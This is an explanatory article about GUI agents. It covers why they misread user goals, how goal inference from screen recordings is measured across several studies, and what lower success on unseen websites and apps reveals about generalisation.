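# Why GUI agents misread user goals across applications, and what their lower accuracy on unseen websites shows about generalisation

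## How a GUI agent turns a request into actions

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates websites and apps through their graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, menus and buttons that people use. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out by clicking, typing and scrolling. *How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?* (Feng and Chen, 2026) gives three commercial examples: OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use for desktop machines, and the Doubao AI Phone, which has an agent inside its operating system. Older automation tools such as Selenium replay steps that a programmer wrote in advance, so they often fail when a page changes. Current GUI agents instead use a large model, trained on text and usually also on images, to work out each step during the task.

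Screens are hard for a machine to work with because, as Feng and Chen point out, layouts differ from device to device, elements move, and the function of a control often depends on how it looks. Two recurring complaints about GUI agents are that they often do something other than what the user wanted, and that they succeed less often on websites and apps that were absent from their training. These problems can have different causes. An agent can fail a task because it has the wrong goal, or because it has the right goal but cannot carry it out on an unfamiliar screen.

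### What the agent sees and what it can do

An agent can observe a screen in several forms. A screenshot is the picture a person would see. On the web, the agent may instead receive the page's element tree, called the document object model (DOM), in which the browser keeps every heading, field and button. The accessibility tree is a related structure that operating systems and browsers provide for screen readers and similar aids. According to *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of how efficiently agents work, this tree lists each element's role, name, value and place in the hierarchy, and includes elements that are not visible on the screen.

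Screenshots and accessibility trees each leave something out. *Tactile* (2026), which proposes a control layer for GUI agents, gives the example of the word "Send". A screenshot shows the word, but usually not whether it belongs to a working button or what should change after a press. An accessibility tree can supply some of that information, but *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes these trees as often incomplete, noisy or inconsistent with what the screen displays. It also cites web pages whose raw element tree runs to 800,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes). Many systems therefore combine a screenshot with a shortened tree.

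A GUI agent can take the same actions as a person, which are clicking, typing, scrolling, dragging, pressing keyboard shortcuts and switching apps. The form of each action depends on what the agent sees. *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* (2025) offers agents two modes. In the structured mode, the agent clicks an element by giving its identifier. In the screen mode, the agent receives an image of 1280 by 720 pixels and must supply the coordinates of each click. It can therefore choose the right button and still miss it by a few pixels, an error that the structured mode rules out.

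### The loop of observing, choosing and acting

Bai and colleagues write the working of a GUI agent as a single line:

$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent has a user goal $g$, an observation $o_t$ of the current screen and a memory $m_t$ of earlier steps. The policy $\pi$, in practice a large model, assigns a probability to each possible action, and the agent samples its next action $a_t$ from this distribution. The action changes the screen, the agent observes the result, and the cycle repeats until the agent stops.

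*A Survey of WebAgents* (Ning, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the same formula, but uses $T$, the user's instruction, where Bai and colleagues use the goal. The instruction is more accurate because no agent receives a goal. The *user goal* is the outcome the user wants, including conditions they don't state. The *instruction* is the words the user gives the agent, which may state only part of that goal. The agent therefore has to rely on *goal inference*, which means working out the user goal from an instruction, from observed behaviour, or from both.

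To get from the goal to a click, an agent also needs planning and grounding. *Planning* means deciding which steps lead to the goal, and *grounding* means finding the element on the current screen that carries out a step. Some agents list sub-tasks before they begin, while others go straight from the instruction and screen to the next action. Bai and colleagues note that some systems run these stages as separate modules and others combine them in one model. In a combined system, an observer sees the click, and perhaps a few sentences of reasoning before it, but no separate record of the goal the agent had settled on.

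### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a GUI agent to "book me a table for Friday". The user wants dinner for four this coming Friday, at about half past seven, near the office, at a restaurant that does not ask for a deposit. All of that is the user goal. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists an objective, constraints, available resources, permissions and completion conditions as the parts of a full task specification. By that standard, the request supplies an objective and one constraint, the day.

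The agent opens a restaurant-booking site and observes a page with fields for place, date, time and party size, and a search button. It infers that the user wants a reservation, and that "Friday" in the request means the next one. It plans to set the date, search, pick a restaurant, pick a time and confirm. It then has to ground the first step, which means finding the element on this page that sets the date, in this case a small calendar icon. The agent clicks the icon and a calendar opens. It now has to observe the new screen and find the square for Friday.

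After the search, the site lists forty restaurants. The agent opens one, chooses a free slot, types the user's name and telephone number, and clicks "Confirm". The recorded sequence of screens and actions in a session is called a *trajectory*. This one might contain a dozen actions. Booking the same dinner on another site would take different actions, because that site might have a drop-down list instead of the calendar, or show the party-size control only after the agent chooses a restaurant.

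### Four places where the task can fail

**The instruction omits part of the goal.** The agent leaves the party size at two, the site's default, and books the top restaurant at six o'clock. These choices are consistent with the instruction. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) argues that such omissions are systematic because people leave out what seems obvious to them, and that a request can remain ill-posed even for an assistant that can carry out every reasonable interpretation of it. Asking the user a question might help in this case, but more accurate clicking would not. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on incompletely specified tasks, estimates that success on tasks with underspecified goals would rise by 15.3 percentage points if agents received the information they ask for.

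**The agent misreads the instruction.** For example, an agent asked to book a restaurant table for Friday lists restaurants with free tables and stops, because it treated the task as a search. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026), a study of phone agents on long tasks, classifies this error as "intent misunderstanding". The agent may observe and retain every fact correctly and still fail because it pursues the wrong sub-goal, destination or criterion of comparison.

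**The agent loses the goal during a long task.** Suppose the user had added "not before seven". The agent starts with that condition, finds one restaurant full, rejects another, compares several menus, and forty screens later accepts a table at 5:45. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent in its June 2026 tests completed 20.6% of them. It found that agents carried out individual actions well, but dropped stated constraints, missed information that arrived midway and guessed when they should have asked.

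This kind of drift is hard to tell from misreading. In one case in *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a Chinese test of phone agents, the instruction was to find a popular coffee shop in a map app, plan a route there by public transport, save it to the favourites and view it there. The agent never saved anything and clicked "Start Navigation". The clicks alone do not show whether it lost track of the saving step or missed it from the start. *MobileBench-OL* classifies the case as a "reasoning and planning failure", a category that covers both misunderstood instructions and faulty plans.

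An agent can understand the goal but fail to find or click the right control. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, distinguish two such failures. In "hidden operation blindness", the right control appears only after another action, such as opening a menu. An agent booking a table for four faces this problem if the site keeps the party size behind a link marked "More options". In a "grounding error", the agent intends to click the right visible target but misses it. They use this label only if the agent's written reasoning identifies the correct target. If the agent meant to click something else, they count the failure as a misunderstanding of the task or the screen.

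Omission, misreading and drift are errors about the goal itself, whereas an agent that misses a control can still have the right goal. Planning errors can be of either kind, which makes it harder for researchers to sort failures into types. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for the models that grade agents' work, defines reasoning-and-planning errors broadly enough to include wrong decomposition of the task, faulty logic and missing knowledge of the software. For example, an agent may understand the goal but plan badly because it does not know that a site requires a login before booking.

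### From actions back to the goal

Researchers use the term "UI automation" for turning an instruction into actions. In *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) studied the reverse task, which they call the inverse of automation. They gave models a person's trajectory, meaning the recorded screens and actions, and asked for a description of what that person wanted. They could reuse automation datasets for this by making the trajectory the input and the original task description the expected answer.

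The backward direction isolates goal inference because the model doesn't have to click anything, but the goal can still be ambiguous. In an example from Berkovitch and colleagues, someone books a table at a sushi restaurant. They may have wanted that restaurant, any sushi restaurant, or anywhere to eat in that area, and the same trajectory fulfils all three goals. The ambiguity here comes from the many details in a trajectory that the user may not have cared about, rather than from conditions the user cares about but left out of an instruction.

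### What a success rate measures

Researchers score agents at two levels. The *step success rate* is the share of steps in which the agent chooses both the right element and the right operation. Clicking a date field counts as a failure if the step required typing in it. The *task success rate* is the share of tasks completed correctly. Errors compound across steps, so an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a seven-step task about 48% of the time, if errors are independent ($0.9^7 \approx 0.48$).

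The way researchers run a test also affects which errors it reveals. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of recorded tasks on real websites, scores each step separately and supplies the correct history of earlier actions every time. An agent that goes wrong at the fifth step therefore starts the sixth as if it had acted correctly, so the test can hide much of the drift that would appear in a live session. Other tests let the agent run freely and check the result. Xu and colleagues describe a messaging task that counts as complete only when the intended message is in the phone's database.

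Researchers test whether an agent's skills carry over by dividing their test data into familiar and unseen websites or apps. Many GUI agents have been *fine-tuned*, meaning that an existing model was trained further on examples of a particular task. A website or app is familiar if it appeared in those examples and *unseen* if it did not. An unseen one may still have appeared in the model's pretraining, its earlier and much broader training. For many phone agents, it is generally unknown whether this happened, as Tran, Koh and colleagues point out in *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026). The *generalisation gap* is the success rate on familiar sites or apps minus the rate on unseen ones, in percentage points. An agent that completes 60% of tasks on familiar sites and 45% on unseen ones has a gap of 15 points.

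The 15-point gap could have different causes. The unseen booking sites may have odd date pickers, so the agent can't find the controls it is looking for. Or they may offer choices that the familiar sites did not, such as a deposit or a seat at the bar, so a vague instruction leaves the agent more to guess. Either problem could produce the same gap, but practice on more interfaces would help with the date pickers, while asking the user would help with the deposit.

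Manual reviews of failed runs give more detail, but their results vary widely. *ElderBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on tasks for older adults, examined 63 failures of an agent named AutoGLM. It attributed 57.1% to misunderstood intent or to the agent misjudging the limits of its abilities, and only 3.2% to errors of vision or action. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), which compares agents that work on screen with those that use text commands, annotated 80 failed screen runs and attributed 38.7% to problems with navigation and finding controls. These studies used different agents, tasks and categories, so their figures do not strictly conflict. Choi and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison because they applied one labelling scheme to one model, GPT-5.4-mini; another AI model assigned the labels. They recorded grounding error rates of 27.5% on desktop tasks and 70.0% on a sample of 50 web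 tasks, where pages crowd many small click targets together.

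## Inferring a goal from what the user did on screen

The possible goals behind the sushi booking were similar, but Berkovitch and colleagues also describe a recording in which the obvious reading was wrong. The user's task was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. Only one truck on the page had them, and it was also the cheapest. Nothing the user did beforehand showed that the wheels mattered. Two annotators who saw the recording but not the task both wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck.

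### Why the wrong guess was a reasonable one

The annotators were wrong about this user, but on the evidence they had guessed well. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$P(g \mid \tau) \propto P(\tau \mid g)\,P(g)$$

Here $g$ is a possible goal and $\tau$ is the trajectory. The prior, $P(g)$, is how common the goal is among users before anyone looks at the clicks. The likelihood, $P(\tau \mid g)$, is how probable these clicks are for someone with that goal. Multiplying the two for each goal and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, $P(g \mid \tau)$, the probability of each goal given the clicks.

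Suppose the rental page lists five trucks, and that 60% of customers want the cheapest, 2% want 12-inch wheels, and 38% will take any truck and choose at random. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of choosing this truck | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest truck | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.600 | 86% |
| 12-inch wheels | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.020 | 3% |
| Any truck | 0.38 | 0.2 | 0.076 | 11% |

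The first two goals explain the click equally well, so which is more likely depends on the prior, and far more people care about price than about wheels. One more click could make wheels the more likely goal. If the customer had first ticked a wheel-size filter, which 80% of the customers who care about wheels would do and only 1% of the others, the probability that the customer wanted 12-inch wheels would rise from 3% to about 70%.

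Without that click, anyone who answers "the cheapest truck" will be wrong about 14% of the customers who chose it. Reading the page more carefully would not help, because the missing information isn't there. Asking the customer would help, and so would knowing their habits, since the prior over goals is different for a haulier who always rents trucks with 12-inch wheels.

Researchers studied this problem as plan recognition long before GUI agents existed. Berkovitch and colleagues recount that some of the foundational systems built probabilistic models on a library of possible plans and goals. A library is less practical for websites, where a user can combine a destination, a date, a price limit and a dozen other conditions. Newer methods have a language model write the goal as a sentence. These models do not list candidate goals with explicit priors, but they still depend on information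 about what people usually want, which they can only have learned in training.

### Deciding whether two descriptions give the same goal

Free-text answers are harder to mark than choices from a list. "Find a table for four" and "book dinner for four people" share few words but may describe the same task. Berkovitch and colleagues therefore compare descriptions by the actions that would complete them. Task A *satisfies* task B if every reasonable trajectory that fulfils A would also fulfil B. Buying the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh satisfies the task of buying a ticket to Edinburgh, but not the reverse. Two descriptions *match* if each satisfies the other, and they *partially match* if only one does.

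Whether carrying out one task satisfies another can depend on the website. On a site that sells large pizzas by default, "order a pepperoni pizza" satisfies "order a large pepperoni pizza". It also depends on what might change. Buying the cheapest flight to London does not satisfy the task of booking a flight there for under $500, even if today's cheapest costs $450, because tomorrow's might cost more.

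For the test itself, Berkovitch and colleagues took web recordings from Mind2Web and phone recordings from a collection named Android in the Zoo. Two language-technology practitioners who did not know the datasets wrote goals for 50 trajectories from each. The researchers also judged 100 descriptions by each of two models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, on each dataset. This is how the descriptions compared with the goals that the recordings were made to fulfil:

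| | Match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web: people | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Web: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| Web: GPT-4 | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Android: people | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Android: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57% | 26% | 17% |
| Android: GPT-4 | 59% | 19% | 22% |

On the web, GPT-4 completely missed the user's goal less often than Gemini did. It lost its points on partial matches, where the description was too general or too specific. The difference matters for an agent that will act on its guess, because a complete miss sends it to do another task, while a partial match might only leave out a detail such as the date.

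Both models date from spring 2024 and are several generations old, so the 22-point gap between people and Gemini on the web is weak evidence about current systems. The manual scores are still more dependable than the same study's automatic scores. GPT-4o, as the grader, agreed only moderately with the human judges (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). On the full Android test set, it gave the two models match rates of 34% and 36%. That set also contained faulty recordings of the kind the researchers removed from the manual sample, where they rejected 17% of the Android examples.

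### What models and people missed

GPT-4 often described the user's steps instead of the goal, and about 12% of its web descriptions began with "Navigate". When it misread the purpose of a task, it tended to write a broad description that left out the important details. Gemini usually understood the general goal but got a date, number or place wrong. On Android, both models mixed up the order of events and misreported whether a setting ended up on or off, which people got right whenever the original goal was clear.

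Because the models were given the whole trajectory, they also sometimes mistakenly included details in the goal that the user found out only along the way. In one case the user wanted to watch the trailer of a top-rated film, and the predicted goal was to watch the trailer for *The Dark Knight*. That goal fits the last click, but someone who had wanted that film from the start would probably have searched for it by name rather than gone through a list of top-rated films.

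People's errors mostly had a different source. On Android, the two annotators matched each other 94% of the time but matched the recorded goal only 76% of the time. Berkovitch and colleagues traced much of this gap to tasks that were already done when the recording began. If the task was to turn on the Wi-Fi and it was already on, the recording shows someone opening the Wi-Fi settings and leaving, and the annotators described exactly that. On the web, the annotators agreed with each other (81%) about as often as with the recorded goal (80%). The recorded goal and both annotators' descriptions all matched for 72% of web recordings, so most of these recordings were probably not ambiguous.

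*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) treats the 80% and 76% as a practical upper bound on this task. It describes the figures as agreement between human descriptions, although the figures measure agreement with the recorded goal. The bound is a sensible rough guide, because no model can recover a condition that left no trace, but it is not a hard limit. The annotators had never seen the datasets, whereas a model fine-tuned on them can learn which conditions the task writers often included. With this better prior, the model could pass 80% without understanding any screen better than a person does. The samples were also small, so the figures could be off by several points.

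### Summarising each step before naming the goal

Cohen and colleagues, a Google group that includes several of the same researchers, wanted to infer goals with a model small enough to run on a phone, so that recordings of the user's screen could stay on the device. They first tried two simple approaches. They used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model describes each interaction in writing and then states the overall goal, and they fine-tuned the model directly on pairs of trajectories and goals. With small models, the written reasoning did not cover the whole trajectory, and the fine-tuned versions left out parts of the goal. They then split the work into two stages.

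In the first stage, the model summarises one interaction at a time. It receives the screenshot, with a red box around the element the user clicked, and a short text such as the element's name and "click". It also receives the interactions just before and after, so the next screenshot can show, for example, that a click on an unlabelled icon on a restaurant site opened a calendar. The summary has one field for relevant details on the screen and another for what the user did.

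The model also tended to guess what the user wanted. The researchers gave it a third field for these guesses and deleted that field before the next stage. For example, if the model guessed at the second click that the user was planning a birthday party, the next stage would not receive that guess.

The second stage takes all the summaries and writes the goal. The researchers fine-tuned a model for this on summaries paired with recorded goals, but at first it made up details because of the training data. Summaries miss things, so a recorded goal might include "for four people" when no summary mentioned the party size. A model trained on many such pairs learns to supply details for which it has no evidence. The researchers therefore used a large language model to remove everything from the training goals that the summaries did not contain.

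To score the results, they used BiFact, a measure that Caduri and colleagues published in 2025. A language model breaks the predicted goal and the true goal into single facts and checks which facts they share. Suppose the true goal has four facts: book a flight, to Los Angeles, on Friday, with an aisle seat. The prediction has five, and three of them are right. *Precision* is the share of predicted facts that are in the true goal, here 3/5. *Recall* is the share of true facts that the prediction covers, here 3/4. *F1* combines them as a harmonic mean:

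$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

On BiFact, a vague description scores lower on recall and an over-detailed one scores lower on precision, so the metric can distinguish the two tendencies that Berkovitch and colleagues saw in GPT-4 and Gemini. BiFact scores are not comparable with their match rates, because a prediction with nine of ten facts right scores well on BiFact but may still not count as a match.

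On Mind2Web, the two-stage method reached an F1 of 0.752 with Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B. The same model scored 0.659 with chain-of-thought prompting and 0.653 with direct fine-tuning, while the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.730 with chain-of-thought prompting. The two-stage method clearly improved the small model's score, but its lead over the large model is less certain because BiFact scores depend on a language model and vary between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.016. On AndroidControl, a set of phone recordings, the two models' scores were nearly equal, at 0.630 and 0.634. All of these models are old, so the comparison is better evidence about the method than about what small models can do today.

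Cohen and colleagues then tested the method with one part removed or changed at a time. Removing the neighbouring interactions lowered F1 on Mind2Web the most, from 0.752 to 0.711. Using free-form summaries lowered it to 0.731. Without fine-tuning in the second stage, recall rose from 0.746 to 0.802 but precision fell from 0.814 to 0.719, because the model wrote longer descriptions that included more of the true facts but also more irrelevant ones. Training on uncleaned goals similarly lowered precision to 0.756 and raised recall to 0.773.

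The summaries omitted 16% of the facts in the true goals, and the second stage dropped 18% of those that remained. The predictions also included facts that didn't belong. Of all the facts in the predictions, 8% had no basis in any summary. Of the rest, 20% appeared in the summaries but were not part of the goal. For instance, the user might have seen a restaurant's opening hours without caring about them.

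In a manual review of 20 predictions, the second stage omitted something important in eight, and the model misunderstood the screen or the user's action in six. Those six were not failures of execution, because no agent clicked anything in these tests. The model got the goals wrong because it misread buttons and pages. An unfamiliar screen can therefore make it harder for an agent both to find a control and to work out what the user wants.

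Some of the measured error came from bad labels. AndroidControl contains goals that could not be inferred from the recordings, such as deleting all emails from a sender who had sent none. When experts rewrote 100 of its goals to match what the recordings showed, the two-stage method's F1 on those examples rose from 0.596 to 0.701, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 0.635 to 0.724. Both gains were larger than the difference between the two systems.

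### Goal inference on unseen websites

If agents fail on unseen websites because they misunderstand what the user wants there, goal inference should get worse on those sites. Mind2Web allows a partial test of this. Its test data has separate parts for new tasks on websites from the training data, for unseen websites, and for whole domains that the training data lacks. In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues give F1 for each part:

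| | New tasks, familiar websites | Unseen websites | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash 8B, chain of thought | 0.651 | 0.692 | 0.656 |
| Flash 8B, direct fine-tuning | 0.606 | 0.674 | 0.665 |
| Flash 8B, two-stage method | 0.732 | 0.817 | 0.747 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, chain of thought | 0.731 | 0.756 | 0.723 |

Every system did better on unseen websites than on familiar ones, the opposite of what we would expect, and the two-stage method did so by 8.5 points. This is probably because the goals on the unseen websites are easier to infer, rather than because unfamiliarity helps. The two systems in the table that relied on prompting also scored higher on those websites, even though they had no fine-tuning on any of the websites and so the split between familiar and unseen doesn't apply to them.

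The trained method outperformed prompting the same small model by 8.1 points on familiar websites, 12.5 on unseen websites and 9.1 in unseen domains. If training had taught the model habits that worked only on the training websites, the gain should have been smaller elsewhere, but it wasn't. Part of the gain comes from splitting the task into stages, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of training.

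Cohen and colleagues interpret the direct fine-tuning results as a sign that the model had become somewhat tied to the tasks and websites in its training data. The scores support this better for tasks than for websites. The model fell furthest behind prompting on familiar websites, by 4.5 points, and trailed by only 1.8 on unseen ones. Its unseen-website score is also hard to reconcile with the precision and recall reported beside it, and may contain an error.

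This evidence is too weak to rule out a modest decline. The researchers cut the test set from 1,005 tasks to 681 to comply with a Google policy on the use of web content, and they do not give the size of each part. A small set of unseen websites could produce differences of several points by chance. But the result does not support the idea that agents fail on new websites mainly because they can no longer tell what people are trying to do there.

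*SummAct* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) had already shown much the same pattern using text descriptions of the user's actions and no screenshots. It first groups the actions into sub-goals, such as "set the number of guests to 1", and a fine-tuned model then combines these into one goal. During training, errors on words that name a detail of the interface count double. Without that weighting, the model described a search for a campground in Orlando on particular dates as a search for hotels there "in March".

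Zhang and colleagues scored their results by cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two sentences and approaches 1 as their meanings converge. The scores were 0.796 for new tasks on familiar websites, 0.802 on unseen websites and 0.755 in unseen domains. Zhang and colleagues attribute the good result on unseen websites to designs that sites in the same domain share. That may be part of the reason, but the same language model without fine-tuning or sub-goals also scored higher on unseen websites (0.380) than on familiar ones (0.348), which again suggests that the tasks on unseen websites were easier. The full system improved on that baseline by slightly less on unseen websites (0.422) than on familiar ones (0.448). This hints at a real loss on unseen websites, but the difference is small and the measure is coarse.

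The same work also used the inferred goal to predict which of 50 candidate elements the user would click next. A model given only the earlier actions chose the right element 34.2% of the time on familiar websites and 30.6% on unseen ones. Adding the inferred goal raised these figures to 47.8% and 40.1%. The goal helped more on familiar websites, so the gap between the two grew from 3.6 to 7.7 points.

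Goal descriptions were about as good on unseen websites as on familiar ones, but the choice of element was clearly worse on unseen websites. This would fit with the main difficulty being to connect a goal to an unfamiliar page. The evidence is indirect, because the similarity scores come from complete trajectories, while the predictions used goals inferred partway through. The model was also predicting a person's next click, which is not quite the same as carrying out a task.

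Results from phone apps are similar but less detailed. For *FC-MIR*, a project of the phone maker vivo, Yang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model on 200 recordings and tested it on 60 from other apps. Fine-tuning raised the similarity between the model's descriptions and the true ones from 0.825 to 0.862, so what it learned carried over to apps it had not trained on. It is unclear whether the model still did worse on new apps than on familiar ones, because the paper reports no comparable score for familiar apps.

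### Guessing before the user has finished

A user's goal is easier to infer from a complete recording than from a partial one. To help with a booking, an assistant has to guess the goal while the user is still clicking, when many more goals are possible. After searching for restaurants on Friday, the user might book, compare prices or just look up an address.

Even when the final screen is available, it is often not enough to infer the user's goal. Yang and colleagues compared goal descriptions based on only the last frame of a screen recording with descriptions based on frames selected from the whole session. On 20 recordings of real phone use, similarity to the true goal was 0.70 with the last frame and 0.76 with the selection. Earlier frames may show the filters and rejected options that explain why the user ended up with what is in the last frame, like the wheel-size filter on the truck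 page.

*EARL* (Pawar, Pedapudi and colleagues) treats early guessing as inverse planning, which means working back from the observed actions to a goal that would make them sensible. The method proposes possible goals at several points during the task. With Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, it inferred goals more accurately than chain-of-thought prompting on three benchmarks, and its advantage was largest when the model had seen only part of the trajectory. This fits the Bayesian account. Early clicks rule out little, so considering several goals should help more than going straight to a single answer.

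Goals are also harder to infer from real phone use because nobody marks where one task ends and the next begins. For *Act2Intention*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected two months of phone logs from 90 people, who stated their intentions as they went along. They used these logs and a larger body of synthetic data to build a test in which a model receives the actions for five consecutive goals and must separate them by goal, then describe each goal.

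Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o placed the boundaries correctly for 20% of the goals and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 69%. Two fine-tuned models, each with about seven billion parameters, placed every boundary correctly. Their descriptions were much weaker, with a similarity of about 0.5 to what the users had written, but this was still well above Gemini's 0.32, the best score among the models without fine-tuning. Yan and colleagues published in August 2026, but the commercial models they tested are from the same period as those in the earlier studies. *GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to open-ended work in complex software, where users may still be exploring what they want.

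The perfect boundary scores probably result partly from how Yan and colleagues gathered their data. Participants stated their intention when the phone detected a switch from one app to another, so a model could find many boundaries just by detecting the switch. That shortcut would fail when someone looks up a restaurant in one app, checks the route in another and sends the address to a friend in a third, all to plan one dinner.

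## Following a goal across several applications

Someone planning a dinner may use a chat app, a calendar and a booking site, and will probably answer an unrelated message along the way. Some screens in that session relate to one goal, some to another and some to none. An agent that watches the session, or takes over halfway through, has to work out which screens belong together as well as what the user wants.

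### Eight screens, two goals

Here is an invented session from one evening:

| | What the screen shows | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chat: Maya suggests dinner for four on Friday, near the user's office | Dinner |
| 2 | Calendar: a meeting on Friday until 7 pm | Dinner |
| 3 | Chat: a colleague asks for the budget file | Budget file |
| 4 | Calendar: Tuesday's meeting, with the file attached | Budget file |
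| 5 | A news feed | Neither |
| 6 | Booking site: restaurants near the office, Friday, four people | Dinner |
| 7 | Chat: Maya says Sam can't come and asks to move dinner to Saturday | Dinner, changed |
| 8 | Booking site: the same search as before | Dinner |

The evidence for the dinner is in three apps. Maya's message gives the party size and the area, and the calendar shows why the user won't want a table before seven. Both goals use the chat and the calendar, so an agent can't tell which goal a screen belongs to just by knowing which app is open.

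Screen 7 changes an existing goal instead of starting a new one. If the user now asks the agent to finish the booking, it should look for a table for three on Saturday and drop the seven o'clock limit, which came from Friday's meeting. It is less clear whether the agent should still look near the office, since the user may not be at work on Saturday, so it would be better to ask.

If goals always came one after another, the agent would only have to find the boundaries between them. Eight screens have seven places where a boundary could fall, so there are $2^7 = 128$ ways to divide them. If goals can interleave, each screen may belong to the dinner, the budget file or neither, regardless of the screens next to it. Even an agent that already knows the two goals then faces $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possibilities.

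### Goals that follow one another

Act2Intention, the phone logs on which fine-tuned models found every boundary between five goals, covers only the simpler case. Yan and colleagues define an intention as one objective behind an unbroken run of actions, so screens 1, 2 and 6 could not belong to a single goal. The full collection has 72,511 intentions and over 700,000 actions in 52 apps. Most of it is synthetic, generated under instructions to produce one brief objective at a time, inside one app. The test data, however, all comes from real users.

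Several changes to the test made the boundaries harder to find. The perfect scores relied on reference descriptions of each action. When a vision model wrote the descriptions from the screenshots instead, the fine-tuned Qwen model placed 92.9% of the goals correctly. Accuracy fell to about 92% in sessions of ten goals instead of five.

Some models had a larger drop in accuracy on sessions from ten people whose logs were absent from the training data. Three fine-tuned models scored between 84.6% and 92.5% on these sessions, compared with between 97% and 100% for users in the training data. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not fine-tuned, scored almost the same on both groups (68.6% and 68.8%), so the new users' sessions were probably not much harder. The fine-tuned models had more likely learned habits of the people in their training data.

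Yan and colleagues also had models predict the user's next goal from the previous 50. The best model chose the right category of goal 54.2% of the time. When the actions were not first grouped into goals and the models had to predict directly from the raw stream, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 34.5% to 12.0%, and that of a fine-tuned Qwen model fell from 50.0% to 8.5%. Part of the drop may be due to length, because the raw streams ran to as many as 12,000 tokens.

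In a final experiment, the researchers passed the predicted goal to a GUI agent, UI-TARS-7B, which carried out the task in a phone emulator. This comes close to measuring the effects of wrong goals and failed execution separately. With predicted goals, the system completed 22.7% of tasks at best. With the true goals, the same agent completed 47.6%. Wrong or vague goals lowered the completion rate by about 25 percentage points, but the agent still failed more than half of the tasks even when given the true goal.

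Wrong goals would probably matter less for an agent that helps with a task already under way, whereas this system had to guess what the user would want next before the user had done anything towards it. The system did somewhat better when it acted only on the 40% of predictions with the highest confidence, completing 29.4% of the tasks it attempted.

### Goals among irrelevant screens

Real sessions also contain screens that serve no goal, like the news feed in the example. *PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can pick out goals from such a mixture. Each model receives a series of screenshots and suggests what the user will want to do next. For instance, given a chat about a weekend meal, it should suggest booking the restaurant before the user has opened a booking app.

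The test has 100 recordings from phones and computers, with about 32 screenshots each. Many switch between several goals, such as arranging a meal and studying course material. The researchers inserted irrelevant screens into every recording, and some recordings contain no goal at all. Each recording comes with three user profiles, because the same search for a home might mean the agent should suggest buying to a wealthy user and renting to a student.

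Three people independently wrote down the goals they saw, and a goal entered the answer key if at least two of them had found it. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the suggestions with this key. The final score combines accuracy on recordings that contain goals with restraint on those that do not:

$$\text{score} = F_1 \times \frac{1}{1 + \ln(1 + n)}$$

Here $n$ is the average number of false suggestions per recording without a goal. A model that makes none keeps its full F1. One false suggestion per recording reduces the score by about 41%, and each additional one reduces it by less.

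Chai and colleagues compared two ways of using the same models. In the plain version, the model sees ten screenshots at a time and answers after the last. In the other, the model keeps a written list of open goals. At each screenshot it can add a goal, return to a suspended one, update the current one or do nothing. It also deletes goals that the user seems to have abandoned. In the dinner session, the model should add the budget file to the list at screen 3, return to the dinner at screen 6 and update the dinner goal at screen 7.

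All results below are percentages except the figures for false suggestions, which come from applying the formula above to the published restraint scores.

| | Precision | Recall | False suggestions per recording without a goal | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | 48.6 | 70.0 | 1.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with list | 53.1 | 79.0 | 2.3 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.2, plain | 32.0 | 83.4 | 8.0 | 12.8 |
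| GPT-5.2, with list | 50.5 | 84.5 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, plain | 40.5 | 69.4 | 2.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, with list | 42.1 | 70.2 | 2.0 | 23.7 |
| Seed-1.8, plain | 43.5 | 68.7 | 1.9 | 23.3 |
| Seed-1.8, with list | 51.8 | 72.7 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| People | 98.8 | 89.7 | 0.04 | 90.4 |

GPT-5.2 found nearly as many of the goals as people did, but without the list it also made about eight suggestions in a recording where the user wanted nothing. The list improved every model's final score, although Gemini made more false suggestions with it than without it.

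The gap between models and people is large, but the method favours people. The answer key contains what human annotators agreed on, and nobody asked the users what they wanted. A person who reads the screens as most people would can therefore score highly even if the user wanted something else. People did less well in the tests by Berkovitch and colleagues, where the right answer was the task carried out in the recording.

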